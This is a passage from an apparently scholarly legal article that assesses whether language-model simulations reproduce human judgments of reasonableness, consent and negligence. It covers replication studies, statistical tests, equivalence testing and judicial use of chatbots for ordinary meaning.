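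Arbel concludes that models are better at showing what tends to matter to people than how much it matters. The cost result is evidence against even the first part of that conclusion. Six of the seven models would lead a lawyer to the right choice between an argument from industry custom and one from the low price of a precaution. But a lawyer who had only the price argument would conclude from the models that it helps considerably, even though Jaeger's participants hardly reacted to it.

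Averages also leave out how individuals decide. In Experiment One, 19 of the 99 people followed common practice in all four verdicts and five followed cost in all four. The other 75 did neither. When practice and cost both favored the defendant, 42 percent still found negligence. Arbel's comparison of averages does not show whether the simulated jurors divide similarly.

### Consent after a lie

In *Commonsense Consent*, Sommers (2020) studied which lies people think undermine consent. In one scenario, a man buys an item to earn reward points for a trip to Europe and plans to give the item to charity. The clerk lies either about what the item is or about the points. On seven-point scales, people rated the lie about the points as more important to the buyer (6.31 versus 5.46), yet they also saw more consent in that version (4.72 versus 3.68).

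The models' average ratings show the same pattern, at 6.41 and 5.00 for importance and 2.42 and 2.08 for consent. Seven of the eight models shifted in the human direction on consent, and seven did on importance. Arbel writes that seven reproduced both halves of the paradox, but the two groups of seven may not be the same models. Gemini 2.5 Pro shifted strongly in the human direction on importance but slightly in the opposite direction on consent. If those results come from the runs with personas, a different model must have failed on importance, and only six reproduced the whole pattern.

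The models' difference in consent ratings, 0.35 points, is a third of the human difference, and the error in their level of consent could decide a case. When the clerk lied about the points, people's average rating was above the scale's midpoint of 4, leaning toward consent, while the models' ratings were well below it. Anyone who used the models to find out whether ordinary people see consent here would get the wrong answer, even though the ratings shifted in the right direction. Arbel speculates that safety training makes models less likely to find consent where there has been deception, but the study cannot test this.

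Arbel also treats the paradox as evidence that models learned from ordinary talk rather than law books, because in the standard legal view a lie that matters to the victim invalidates consent. But common law has long distinguished fraud in the factum, a deception about what is being done, from fraud in the inducement, a deception about some side matter, and only the first defeats consent. Sommers concludes that lay intuition roughly follows this distinction. A model could therefore have learned the pattern from legal texts.

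Researchers have not settled what produces the pattern in people either. The usual explanation is that some lies go to the essence of the act. *Commonsense Consent and Action Representation* (2023) points out that this explanation needs a measure of essence that does not depend on judgments of consent.

Arbel's test also covers only a small part of the original study. Sommers divided 604 participants among three scenarios, and Arbel used only the sale. In another scenario, a volunteer for a medical demonstration learns that the professor lied either about which body part would be examined or about whether the students would learn anything from the exam. People showed the same pattern in all three scenarios. Repeating the other two with models would be an easy way to find out whether the models' success depends on the details of the sale.

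### Hidden fees

The third study tests whose answers the models' raw scores resemble, with no randomized change in the facts. *Consumer Psychology and the Problem of Fine Print Fraud* (Furth-Matzkin and Sommers, 2019) adapted a Federal Trade Commission enforcement case. William buys a car with a payment plan called "Frank's No Fee Financing". The salesperson says there are no fees, but the contract, which William signs without reading, adds a $2.99 fee to every payment. Fifty-seven lay people and 57 students and alumni of Harvard and Yale law schools rated three statements from 1 to 7.

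| Statement | Lay people | Legally trained people |
|---|---|---|
| A court would probably require William to pay | 5.65 | 4.35 |
| William consented to the fees | 4.77 | 3.51 |
| It is fair to require William to pay | 3.26 | 2.79 |

All eight models ranked enforceability highest, consent second and fairness lowest. Three items can be ranked in six ways, so the models are unlikely to have agreed by chance. But Arbel acknowledges that both human groups gave the same ranking, so it cannot be used to tell whether a model answers like a consumer or like a lawyer.

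Arbel measured how far each model's three averages were from those of lay people and those of the legally trained group. Five of the eight models were closer to lay people, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Mistral Medium were closer to the legally trained group. If each model had an even chance of being closer to either group, five or more would be closer to lay people 36 percent of the time, so the result is no evidence that models judge like lay people. On average, the models matched lay people on enforceability, fell about halfway between the groups on consent, and gave lower fairness ratings than lay people did.

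Arbel also reports that 23 of 24 model averages, three for each model, fell within one standard deviation of the lay average. This is a loose standard, because the lay answers had standard deviations of about two points on a seven-point scale. All three averages of the legally trained group would also fall within that range.

The same article reports a sharper experiment. Furth-Matzkin and Sommers told about 100 other people a similar story and asked what they would do in the consumer's place. For half of them, the contract disclosed the fee in the fine print, and for the rest, it didn't mention the fee. With the fine print, 73 percent said they would simply pay and 10 percent said they would seek a legal remedy. Without it, 15 percent said they would pay and 57 percent said they would seek a legal remedy. A silicon randomized trial of this experiment would test a large and surprising effect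 and separate the influence of the fine print from that of the lie.

### What persona prompts changed

Persona prompts improved some results and worsened others. In the negligence study, they cut the models' average error on cost from 5.64 to 3.30 points but raised the error on common practice from 3.52 to 4.72. In the consent study, the models rated the importance of the lie about points at the top of the scale about 73 percent of the time without personas and about 42 percent with them, but personas did little to raise the low consent ratings. In the fee study, personas moved the average model about 0.3 points closer to lay people on each question.

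The last improvement is hard to interpret. Six of eight models moved closer, which would happen by chance about 14 percent of the time, although a test that also uses the size of each move just reaches significance (p = 0.049). The human averages come from 57 lay participants and have standard errors of 0.23 to 0.28, barely smaller than the gain of 0.3.

The personas and the human panel also represent different populations. Arbel's personas resemble the American public, with an average age of about 46. The lay participants came from Mechanical Turk, whose workers are younger, more educated and more Democratic than national samples, according to a source that Furth-Matzkin and Sommers quote. So even a persona prompt that worked perfectly might move a model's answers away from the panel's.

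Arbel cannot rule out that personas merely add random noise. Shuffling the descriptions could test this, because the personas would vary as much as before but no longer match the population. If shuffled personas help just as much, the benefit does not come from the demographic details.

### Sessions are not people

Arbel's negligence study collected 5,529 usable answers from AI models and found an effect of common practice with a p-value of 2.9 × 10⁻²⁰¹. This means only that the same models would almost certainly show a difference again if given the same vignettes and prompts, although the same p-value would be overwhelming evidence in an experiment on people.

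Suppose a model always answers 17 when a precaution is common and always 6 when it is rare. A thousand sessions would yield an extremely small p-value, but the researcher would have learned only two numbers. The sessions all draw from one set of learned probabilities, so their agreement is not agreement among separate minds, as it would be with a thousand people. Personas add variety, but the same model generates every persona's answers.

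For a claim about models in general, the sample size should be the number of models, which is seven or eight. Arbel counts models this way in several tests. In the consent study, seven successes out of eight give p = 0.035. In the negligence study, six of seven models ranked practice above cost, which gives p = 0.06. These p-values assume that the models are independent, but Bang and colleagues found that leading models mostly err in the same direction. If eight models provide only as much information as three independent ones, a unanimous result gives p = 0.125.

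The sample size for a claim about negligence cases in general is the number of vignettes, which was four, and running more sessions on the same vignettes would not increase it. The consent and fee studies had one scenario each. Psychologists call the error of generalizing from a few test items the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy, after an article that Hullman and colleagues cite.

The human samples were also small, with roughly 100 people for each version of Sommers's sale scenario. Arbel puts the 95 percent confidence interval for Jaeger's 4.98 points at 3.39 to 6.58. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 6.23 falls within that interval and so counts as a match on common practice, although the true human effect could be about half that size. Such imprecise human estimates can make models look closer to people, or further from them, than they are.

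### What the models may have remembered

All three human studies appeared by 2021 and the models date from 2025, so there is a serious possibility that the studies were in the models' training data. Arbel's own standard is that the scenarios should be unlikely to appear in the training data, and these do not meet it. Jaeger's appendix contains every vignette in full, and the abstract includes the finding that judgments depended on other people's behavior and never on cost.

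Arbel replies that the trial measures how a model's verdict shifts between two versions of a scenario. A model may have memorized that reasonable care requires salting an icy sidewalk, but it cannot predict which change the researcher will make, and no session has access to another's answers. This guards against one kind of memorization, because a model that has learned a fixed verdict about sidewalks will give it under both versions and the difference will be zero.

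This reply does not work against memory of the finding itself. A model that has learned that people blame defendants more for omitting common precautions will give a high score when 90 percent of people in the vignette take the precaution and a low one when 10 percent do. It can do this without access to the other sessions, because the figure is in the vignette. Fresh sessions stop a model from comparing versions, which is a separate problem. The reply also does not apply to the fee study, where Arbel compares raw scores.

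The models' mistakes are better evidence for Arbel, because they suggest that the models were not repeating the published numbers, though they may have retained the general findings. A model repeating Jaeger's results should have shown almost no effect of cost and a smaller effect of practice, and one repeating Sommers's results should not have put consent so low. Arbel concedes that some leakage remains possible.

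A new experiment could settle much of this. Jaeger's third and fourth experiments varied the share of others taking the precaution across five levels, from 0 to 90 percent, and found that blame rose fairly steadily with that share. A researcher could write new vignettes, use levels that Jaeger did not test, such as 35 and 70 percent, and collect human and simulated answers at the same time. A model that has only learned that common precautions matter would then have no published results for those levels to copy.

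### Larger sets of repeated experiments

Three studies are too few to show how often a simulation gets a new experiment right. Outside law, *A Large-Scale Replication of Scenario-Based Experiments in Psychology and Management* by Cui and colleagues used language models to repeat 156 published experiments. The models reproduced 73 to 81 percent of main effects but only 46 to 63 percent of interactions, according to *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (2026).

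A main effect is the influence of one fact alone, such as a crowded store shortening the time allowed to clean up a spill. An interaction occurs when one fact changes the influence of another, for example if crowding matters more when the spill is oil than when it is rice. Legal standards that depend on all the circumstances involve many interactions, so the lower figure may be more relevant.

Cui and colleagues also tested effects that the original experiments had not found in people, and the models produced statistically significant results for up to 83 percent of them. If 100 of 200 facts influenced people, then at the highest rate for each kind, the models would show a significant effect for 81 of the 100 facts that matter and 83 of the 100 that do not. A lawyer could not then use the significance of a simulated effect to tell whether the fact matters to people. The models probably do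 somewhat better than this, because some of the original experiments were too small to detect real effects. The many sessions also make trivial differences significant, so the size of a simulated effect is more useful than its significance.

Jaeger's cost result fits this pattern, and the models' effect of 4.41 points was not trivial. Research on mental accounting, the habit of treating money differently depending on its source or purpose, offers a parallel. *NormCoRe* describes work in which models only partly showed this habit and behaved substantially more rationally than people. If models generally give too much weight to costs and benefits, simulated jurors will tend to resemble the economist's reasonable person more than real jurors do.

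Most early tests could not have caught such errors, because they checked only whether effects went in the same direction. *Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas* (2024), which repeated 133 findings from 45 experiments on media effects, also checked statistical significance and included findings where people had shown no significant effect. It cautions that two null results do not prove that an effect is absent. For that, a researcher needs an equivalence test, which checks whether the effect is smaller than a margin fixed in advance.

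Cui and colleagues found that models did worse on socially sensitive topics. This matters because courts rely heavily on reasonableness in cases about harassment, discrimination and sexual consent. Much of Sommers's article concerns sex obtained by deception, but the scenario that Arbel repeated is about reward points. A model's success on that scenario is weak support for using it in socially sensitive cases.

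The most favorable results come from Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*. They used GPT-4 to simulate 70 survey experiments with nationally representative American samples. The original researchers had preregistered their plans, which makes the human results more trustworthy than most. Across 476 effects, the simulated and actual results had a correlation of 0.85, at least as high as human forecasters achieved.

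The published version, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants. Correlations stayed high for studies that were not public when GPT-4's training data ended. This supports Arbel's case because it shows that a model can predict experimental results that were not in its training data. But these were general survey experiments, and the finding does not rule out that the models had memorized Jaeger or Sommers.

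Predictions can also correlate highly with true effects while getting their sizes badly wrong. If the true effects of three changes are 1, 2 and 3 points and a model predicts 3, 6 and 9, the correlation is perfect even though every prediction is three times the true effect. GPT-4 systematically overestimated effects. A regulator could still use such a model to choose the most promising of several warning labels for testing, but not to estimate how many consumers a label would help. The correlations were lower in a second set of 15 megastudies (very large experiments that compare many treatments at once), though similar to those of pooled expert forecasts.

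Arbel wants judges to check their intuitions against a simulation, so the model has to predict lay judgments better than judges do. Arbel did not test this, but a researcher could, much as others have compared models with forecasters. The researcher would show judges both versions of Jaeger's cases, ask how much people's ratings would differ between them, and score the judges and the models against the same human results. A model that exaggerates effects might still be more accurate than a judge who expects jurors to apply the Hand formula.

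More recent work tends to use simulated answers to supplement a human experiment. Van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, consider simulation unreliable on its own and study ways of combining it with a randomized trial on people. Their methods extend the statistical correction described earlier to the difference between two versions of a vignette, and some weight the model's predictions separately for each version. In Jaeger's design, even a modest human sample in the low-cost and high-cost versions would have revealed the models' error on cost, which averaged about three points.

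## Comparing simulated answers with human panels

Arbel's repeated experiments mainly tested whether simulated answers shifted in the same direction as human answers. Patel and colleagues directly measured the level and spread of answers, using newly collected human responses to twenty-five questions about reasonable amounts.

Thirteen of the questions come from Tobia's 2018 study and twelve are new. They ask about quantities such as the weeks a person waits for a criminal trial, the interest rate on a loan, the hours a 12-year-old can stay home alone and the number of data breaches a technology company has in a year. The 500 participants came from Prolific, an online platform for paid research. The published percentages imply that 247 of them gave reasonable amounts and 253 gave ideal ones. After extreme values are removed, a typical question has about 230 people's reasonable amounts to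 compare with about 500 answers from the twenty-six models, all of which date from 2024 or 2025.

### What the three tests detect

Patel and colleagues used three statistical tests because two sets of answers can differ in more than one way. The Brown-Forsythe test compares spread. It takes the distance of each answer from the median of its own group,

z = |answer − group median|,

and checks whether the average distance is the same for people and models. With two groups, the statistic is

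W = (mean z of people − mean z of models)² / [s² × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂)],

where s² is the pooled variance of the distances and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of answers. A large W means that one group's answers are more scattered, but it does not reveal which group's.

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares the whole distributions. For any amount x, let F(x) be the share of a group's answers at or below x. The statistic is the largest gap between the two shares,

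D = maximum over x of |F(x) for people − F(x) for models|.

The test statistic is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. The test can detect a difference in level, spread or shape, but does not show which of these differs.

The Brunner-Munzel test detects direction. Draw one model answer M and one human answer H at random. The test estimates the chance that the model's is higher, with ties split evenly:

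A = P(M > H) + ½ × P(M = H).

If A is 0.5, neither group tends to give higher answers.

Comparing only the direction in which people's and models' answers differ can miss a difference in spread. When asked how many loud events a football field near a quiet neighborhood may hold each year, people gave much more scattered answers than the models did (W = 186), even though A was almost perfectly balanced at 0.52. On the question about the wait for a criminal trial, the spread was nearly the same (W = 0.15), but the median was 6 weeks for people and 12 for models, and A was 0.79.

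With twenty-five questions, some differences would look significant by chance, so Patel and colleagues used a Bonferroni correction, which in effect multiplies each p-value by 25. After the correction, people and models differed significantly in spread on 20 questions, in overall distribution on 23 and in direction on 19. Sixteen questions showed all three. But the directional differences were mostly moderate. Only four questions had an A of at least 0.8 or at most 0.2: immigrant detention, attorneys' fees, odometer error and car makers' spending on safety.

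### A close match and a wide gap

None of the three tests found a significant difference in answers about how many weeks late a construction project may reasonably run. A was 0.52, D was 0.14, and the plotted distributions overlap closely. The only other question with no significant difference on any test was how many inappropriate comments a coworker may make before someone should report them.

When asked how many days the government may detain an immigrant in order to remove them from the country, people gave a median answer of 10 days and models gave a median of 90. A random model answer exceeded a random human answer about 94 percent of the time (A = 0.94). At some number of days, the share of human answers at or below that number was 78 percentage points larger than the share of model answers (D = 0.78).

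The 90 days may come from American immigration law, which generally gives the government that long to remove a person after a final removal order. A model that has learned this figure may repeat it when asked what is reasonable, which people who don't know the law can't do. If so, the models answered a question about a standard with a rule, as they did with the landlord's 24 hours.

Patel and colleagues conclude that the models generally track human judgments and that no median or mean is "wildly divergent" from the human one. That is hard to reconcile with a ninefold difference in how long the state may lock someone up. Their conclusion is fairer for questions such as the traffic stop, where the medians are 12 and 15 minutes.

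| Question | Median, people | Median, models | A (chance that the model's answer is higher) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic stop (minutes) | 12 | 15 | 0.66 |
| Wait before criminal trial (weeks) | 6 | 12 | 0.79 |
| GPS tracking without a warrant (weeks) | 1 | 2 | 0.62 |
| Immigrant detention (days) | 10 | 90 | 0.94 |
| Car maker's profits spent on safety (%) | 15 | 5 | 0.17 |
| Chance that a polluter pollutes again (%) | 50 | 30 | 0.29 |
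| Non-compete restriction (months) | 6 | 12 | 0.78 |

Patel and colleagues give the medians for the GPS question as one and two days in their text, but the question asked for weeks and their tables are labeled in weeks. The medians are therefore almost certainly one and two weeks, so the gap is probably seven extra days of warrantless tracking rather than one. An earlier version of the paper has the same error.

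The significance of the smaller gaps is also less certain than it looks, because the tests treat about 500 runs as 500 independent answers. As with Arbel's sessions, the sample size for a claim about language models in general is the number of models, which is at most twenty-six here. For the time allowed to return a product, A was 0.41. With 515 independent answers, the standard error of A would be about 0.023, so 0.41 is almost four standard errors below 0.5. With twenty-six, the standard error would be about 0.060, so 0.41 is only one and a half standard errors below 0.5. By this rough calculation, about eight of the nineteen directional differences would remain significant after the correction, including detention and six of the other seven largest.

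 The eighth, on the chance that a polluter pollutes again, is the closest to the threshold.

### Narrow answers

For 22 questions, Patel and colleagues also report the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of a group's answers from the group's own median. The models' answers were less spread out than people's on 13 questions, equally spread out on four and more spread out on five. On the price of a demonstration permit, half of the human answers were $75 or more from the human median, while at least half of the model answers were exactly $50. But on immigrant detention, the deviation was 60 days for models and 8 days for people.

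The models' answers often vary less than people's, but not always. Four of the 20 significant Brown-Forsythe results come from questions where the models' median deviation was larger than people's, so these four probably reflect too much spread in the models' answers.

Pooling the models' answers also hides how little a single model's answers vary. If each model always gave the same number, but that number differed between models, the pooled answers would look varied, while a lawyer who used one model would see no variation. Patel and colleagues do not separate disagreement between models from variation within each model.

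The same pattern appears in opinion research. Bisbee (2024), in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data*, prompted ChatGPT with personas and asked it to rate eleven social and political groups. The average ratings were close to those in a large American election survey, but individual ratings varied less.

Persona prompts can add too much variation between demographic groups and too little within them. Smith (2026), in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, a Pew Research Center study, found that synthetic respondents exaggerate differences between demographic groups and make some answers look nearly universal. A simulated panel could then have the right overall spread even though its conservatives all agree with each other, because its conservatives and liberals are too far apart. Checking the spread within groups as well as across the whole panel would reveal this.

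### The lean toward government and companies

The models gave longer limits than people did for traffic stops, waits for trial, warrantless tracking and immigrant detention. Patel and colleagues describe this as a lean toward the government. They see a weaker lean toward companies, because the models gave lower figures for expected spending on car safety and for polluters' likelihood of reoffending, and longer limits for non-compete restrictions.

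Some of the models' other results point the opposite way. Their answers for what a city should charge for a demonstration permit were lower than people's (A = 0.32), which favors protesters over the government. Their answers also allowed smaller cost overruns on a building contract (A = 0.22) and tended to allow fewer data breaches (A = 0.36), neither of which helps companies. The question about polluters asks for a prediction, so a low answer may reflect optimism rather than sympathy.

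The lean toward government is the better supported of the two, because four of the five relevant questions fit it and one shows a very large gap. But Patel and colleagues acknowledge that they did not design the questions to measure either lean. A proper test would specify in advance which side each answer favors, and include enough questions that a model's memory of a few statutes could not decide the result.

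### Whose answers the models resemble

Patel and colleagues also compared the models with different groups of participants. They rescaled each question so that all 25 counted about equally, and treated a set of 25 answers as a list of coordinates. The similarity of two such lists, a and b, is the cosine of the angle between them,

cosine = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σ aᵢ² × √Σ bᵢ²),

which is 1 when the two sets of answers are proportional. They then repeatedly drew answers at random from the models and from each group and averaged the similarities.

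| Groups compared | Average similarity to the models | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Men / women | 0.702 / 0.695 | 0.10 |
| White / non-white | 0.702 / 0.686 | 0.22 |
| 45 and over / under 45 | 0.706 / 0.691 | 0.20 |
| Bachelor's degree or more / less education | 0.706 / 0.687 | 0.25 |

The models' answers were only slightly closer to those of men, white people, older people and graduates. The difference was largest for education, but even there, a random set of answers from the graduates would be closer to the models' answers than a random set from the less educated group only about 57 percent of the time. With no difference between the groups, this would be 50 percent.

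All four differences are reported as highly significant, but this reflects the number of random draws. The published figures imply about 10,000 draws per group, and drawing more can make any nonzero difference significant. The evidence still comes from 247 people, about 64 of whom reported an ethnicity other than white alone. The gaps could also arise if the less similar groups gave more scattered answers, since scattered answers tend to be further from tightly bunched ones. However, comparing the groups' medians shows the same pattern.

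The human groups differed significantly on only three questions. Graduates gave higher figures than non-graduates for attorneys' fees, and men gave higher figures than women for interest rates and permit prices. All the model families were closer to graduates on attorneys' fees, and four were closer to men on interest rates.

*Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) tested digital twins, which simulate individual survey respondents, and also found them especially error-prone for particular groups, in this case Republicans and Black adults.

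### What the design leaves out

The questions contain almost no facts, unlike the cases courts decide. When asked for a reasonable interest rate, one person may picture a mortgage and another a credit card, so they can give very different numbers even if they would agree about either loan. Part of the spread in human answers may therefore come from people imagining different cases rather than applying different standards. A more detailed vignette would remove that part, and the models' answers might then look less unusually uniform. Patel and colleagues chose bare questions because they match Tobia's and are easy to compare.

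The models also had to answer without any reasoning. Some, such as DeepSeek R1, are built to reason at length before answering, so the instruction may have made them more likely to give the first familiar number. People didn't deliberate much either, finishing the 25 questions and a demographic questionnaire in under seven minutes on average, or about 16 seconds per question. The comparison is therefore between two sets of quick impressions, and a jury's considered judgment might differ from both.

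Patel and colleagues also trimmed outliers, removing any answer that fell outside the middle half of answers by more than one and a half times that half's width. They argue that this is cautious, because cutting extreme human answers makes people look more like the models. But they trimmed the models' answers too, and where most models agree, the rule can delete the few that don't. For the question about the time allowed to accept a business contract, trimming and the removal of unusable replies left 392 of 520 model answers. These removals may account for some of the narrow spread in the models' answers to that question.

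The immigrant detention question is missing 28 of its 247 human answers, more than any other question. If most of the missing answers were very long periods, including them would raise the human median somewhat, but probably not enough to close a gap of 80 days.

### Why no significant difference does not mean agreement

The close match on construction delay depends heavily on the Bonferroni correction. Without it, the published statistics give p-values of about 0.02 for spread and 0.005 for the whole distribution, both below the usual threshold of 0.05. The median deviation was half a week for the models and two weeks for people. The correction reduces false findings of difference, but it also makes it easier for a researcher to show agreement with every question added.

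A small panel can also hide a gap between simulated and human answers. Suppose a simulation's average answer for a reasonable delay is half a week longer than the panel's, human answers have a standard deviation of four weeks, and the simulation has enough runs that its own sampling error is negligible. With 50 people, the standard error is 4 / √50, or 0.57 weeks, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the gap runs from −0.6 to 1.6 weeks. The interval includes zero, so the difference is not significant, but it also includes a gap of a week and a half.

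An equivalence test starts by assuming that the gap between the simulation and the human panel is at least as large as a chosen margin, and the simulation passes only if the data rule out such a gap in either direction. The usual method is two one-sided tests at the 5 percent level, which amounts to requiring the whole 90 percent confidence interval to lie inside the margin. Here is the example with an illustrative margin of one week.

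| Panel | Observed gap | Significant difference? | 90% interval | Equivalent within one week? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 people | 0.5 weeks | No | −0.4 to 1.4 | Not shown |
| 400 people | 0.5 weeks | Yes | 0.2 to 0.8 | Yes |

The larger panel shows that the simulation is slightly wrong and also that the error is tolerable. The smaller one shows neither.

The same method can test the direction of the answers on construction delay. Suppose the margin for A is 0.40 to 0.60, again only for illustration. If all 514 model answers count as independent, the 90 percent interval is roughly 0.48 to 0.56 and the simulation passes. If only the twenty-six models count as independent, the interval is roughly 0.42 to 0.62 and it fails. Passing would establish agreement only on direction. A test of spread would need a very wide margin to accept the models' answers, which are a quarter as scattered as people's.

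Statistics cannot determine how close simulated and human answers must be to count as equivalent, because that depends on the dispute. A one-week difference may be trivial for a two-year building project but decisive for a kitchen renovation. Researchers should set this margin before seeing the results. Otherwise, someone who finds a gap of 0.8 weeks can decide that one week is close enough.

### How closely people agree with themselves

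A simulation whose answer differs slightly from a human panel's may match the panel as closely as another sample of people would. The level of agreement between human samples, called the human ceiling, is therefore a fair standard for judging the simulation.

The researcher can estimate the ceiling for a panel's averages by splitting the panel at random and comparing the two halves' averages. In the example above, the halves of a 100-person panel would differ by more than half a week in most random splits. If a simulation misses the full panel's average by half a week, its error is therefore often no larger than the gap between the halves.

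With many vignettes on the same scale, the researcher can correlate the two halves' averages. If the correlation is r, the reliability of the full panel is estimated as

2r / (1 + r),

because the full panel is twice as large as each half. With r = 0.80 the reliability is 0.89. Even a simulation that knew the population's true averages would then correlate with the panel's at only about √0.89, or 0.94, since the rest of the variation is sampling noise. Patel and colleagues report no split-half comparison, although their data would allow one for each question.

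When the target is an individual's answer, researchers can ask that person the same question again. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, did this with 1,052 American adults. Each person had a two-hour interview with an AI interviewer and answered questions from the General Social Survey, then answered them again two weeks later. The researchers gave a model each person's interview and had it predict that person's survey answers.

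The study became known for a figure of 85 percent. As *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains, this does not mean that the simulations gave people's answers 85 percent of the time. It is a normalized accuracy,

simulation's agreement with the person / person's agreement with their own earlier answers,

so the simulations were 85 percent as good at reproducing people's answers as the people themselves were. Simulations based only on demographic facts reached about 70 percent.

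Park and colleagues have since repeated the analysis with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and now report the raw figures. People repeated their own answers 79.5 percent of the time. The table also shows each result as a share of that 79.5 percent ceiling and as improvement over the score for always giving the sample's most common answer.

| Prediction based on | Raw accuracy | Share of the ceiling | Progress from the commonest answer to the ceiling |
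|---|---|---|---|
| The sample's commonest answer | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |

The demographic row matters most for legal simulations, because most persona prompts resemble it. It reaches 76 percent of the ceiling, but always giving the most common answer does almost as well. Normalized accuracy is therefore informative only when compared with a simple baseline.

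Retest agreement is also not a strict maximum for a model's accuracy. If someone answers "reasonable" with a probability of 80 percent whenever asked, two of their answers will match 68 percent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), but a model that always predicts "reasonable" will be right 80 percent of the time. A model can therefore score above retest agreement without predicting people's answers better than they could themselves.

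Simulations can predict individuals' answers accurately and still misrepresent the group. With demographic prompts, the standard deviation of the simulated answers was 70 percent of that of the human answers, and the average correlation between attitudes and political ideology was 0.57, compared with 0.26 among humans. Adding the interviews and surveys improved these figures to 87 percent and 0.38. In five repeated experiments, including one on how perceived intent affects blame, the simulations with this added information still overestimated effects by a median factor of 4.9. The older GPT-4o showed little narrowing of spread with demographic prompts, so newer models do not necessarily reproduce the spread of human answers better.

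### Whether a model fits the panel better than a person does

Another benchmark is how well one member of a panel predicts the others' answers. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) turns this into a test of whether a model can replace human annotators, the people who label or rate research material. The test needs at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 items, which in law would be vignettes.

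The researcher sets aside one person and, for each vignette, measures how far that person's answer is from the remaining people's answers and how far the model's is. For numerical answers the measure is the root mean squared error,

√[average of (answer − each remaining person's answer)²].

The model wins a vignette if its error is no larger than the person's, and the person wins if the reverse holds, so both win a tie. The model beats that person if

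model's share of wins > person's share of wins − ε

by a statistically significant amount. The researcher repeats this with each person set aside in turn and corrects for the number of comparisons. The model passes if it beats at least half of the people.

The allowance ε lets a model pass while doing slightly worse than a person, because the model costs less. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.1 when the annotators are ordinary online workers and 0.2 when they are experts. The allowance makes sense for labeling thousands of restaurant reviews, but it is harder to justify when a party offers simulated answers as evidence, because its opponent doesn't share the savings. Setting ε to zero would remove the allowance.

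The test's main limitation for reasonableness is that it rewards typical answers. Suppose three people say that a store has 5, 10 and 15 minutes to clean up a spill, and the model says 10. Each person is set aside in turn, and that person's answer and the model's are compared with the other two. When the first or third person is set aside, the model's root-mean-square error is 3.5 minutes and the person's is 7.9. When the second is set aside, both errors are 5. The model does at least as well as each person, although its answer doesn't show that people disagree. Calderon and colleagues prove more generally that, for numerical answers, a model that always gives the panel's mean gets a perfect score.

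In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025), GPT-4.5's ratings were closer to the group's average than those of any of the 555 participants. This is strong evidence that the model can estimate a group's average opinion, but it doesn't indicate whether repeated runs would reproduce the group's range of opinions.

In Calderon and colleagues' main experiments, at least one model passed on nine of ten datasets, though success varied with the task. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to panels in which different people judge different items, as is common in online surveys. The test repeatedly draws several human answers per item, replaces one with the model's, and checks whether agreement within the panel falls by more than a set margin. Models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset with the default prompt,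 and in 95 with each model's best prompt.

Omar and colleagues use a non-inferiority test, which checks only whether the model reduces agreement. They reject equivalence testing because it would fail a model that increases agreement. More agreement is usually welcome when labeling data, but it can be an error when simulating a jury pool, so an equivalence test is the better choice whenever the spread of answers matters.

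Researchers could try the original test on legal reasonableness without collecting new data. Patel and colleagues' participants all answered the same questions, and the test counts wins question by question, so it doesn't matter that some answers are in dollars and others in weeks. The 25 questions are fewer than Calderon and colleagues recommend, but they are enough for a first attempt using a statistical test designed for small samples.

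### How many people are enough

Panel size limits each of these conclusions differently. If human answers have a standard deviation of four weeks and the simulation is exactly right, an equivalence test of the average needs about 137 people for an 80 percent chance of showing agreement within one week. Halving the margin to half a week quadruples the number of people needed, to about 550. Both numbers are higher if the simulation is slightly wrong.

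A small panel can be unanimous even when the wider population is divided. Suppose one person in ten thinks a delay is unreasonable. A panel of ten has a 35 percent chance of including nobody with that view, and a panel of 30 has a 4 percent chance. A unanimous simulation could therefore match a small unanimous panel and still miss the view of a substantial minority.

Estimates for groups within a panel are less precise because each group has fewer people. With all 247 participants, a percentage near 50 has a margin of error of about 6 points. For the roughly 64 non-white participants, the margin is about 12 points.

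## Changing the wording of the question

Most comparisons with human panels use a single wording of each question, so a simulation might match people on that wording but not on another that means the same thing. Researchers check for this by rewording a question without changing its meaning, which should leave the model's answers the same. They also change a word or two so that the facts differ, which should change the model's answers as it changes people's. A model that answers "reasonable" to every question passes the first test perfectly, so that test means little without the second.

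### Asking a chatbot what a word means

Much of the evidence on rewording concerns a related legal question, the ordinary meaning of words in contracts and statutes. As in *Leonard*, the court asks how an ordinary person would understand something. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2026) quotes Chief Justice John Roberts, who suggested from the bench that polling 100 ordinary speakers would probably be the most useful way to settle such questions.

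In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co.* (2024), the parties disputed whether James Snell was "landscaping" when he installed an in-ground trampoline with a retaining wall and a decorative wooden cap. EDRM's *Eleventh Circuit Judge Admits to Using ChatGPT to Help Decide a Case* (2024) reprints a separate opinion in which Judge Kevin Newsom proposed that courts consider whether chatbots could help with such questions. The insurer won because Snell had denied any work on playground equipment in his insurance application, as Colorado Lawyer's *The Plain and Ordinary Meaning of Insurance Contracts* explains, and not because of the chatbots.

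Newsom returned to the idea in *United States v. Deleon*, a case about whether someone threatened with a gun was "physically restrained" under a sentencing provision. In each case Newsom asked chatbots directly for the ordinary meaning of the disputed words. Newsom argued that models can predict how ordinary people use words because they learn from an enormous range of writing, from dissertations to comment threads. In *Deleon*, Newsom described a more modest role for models, alongside dictionaries.

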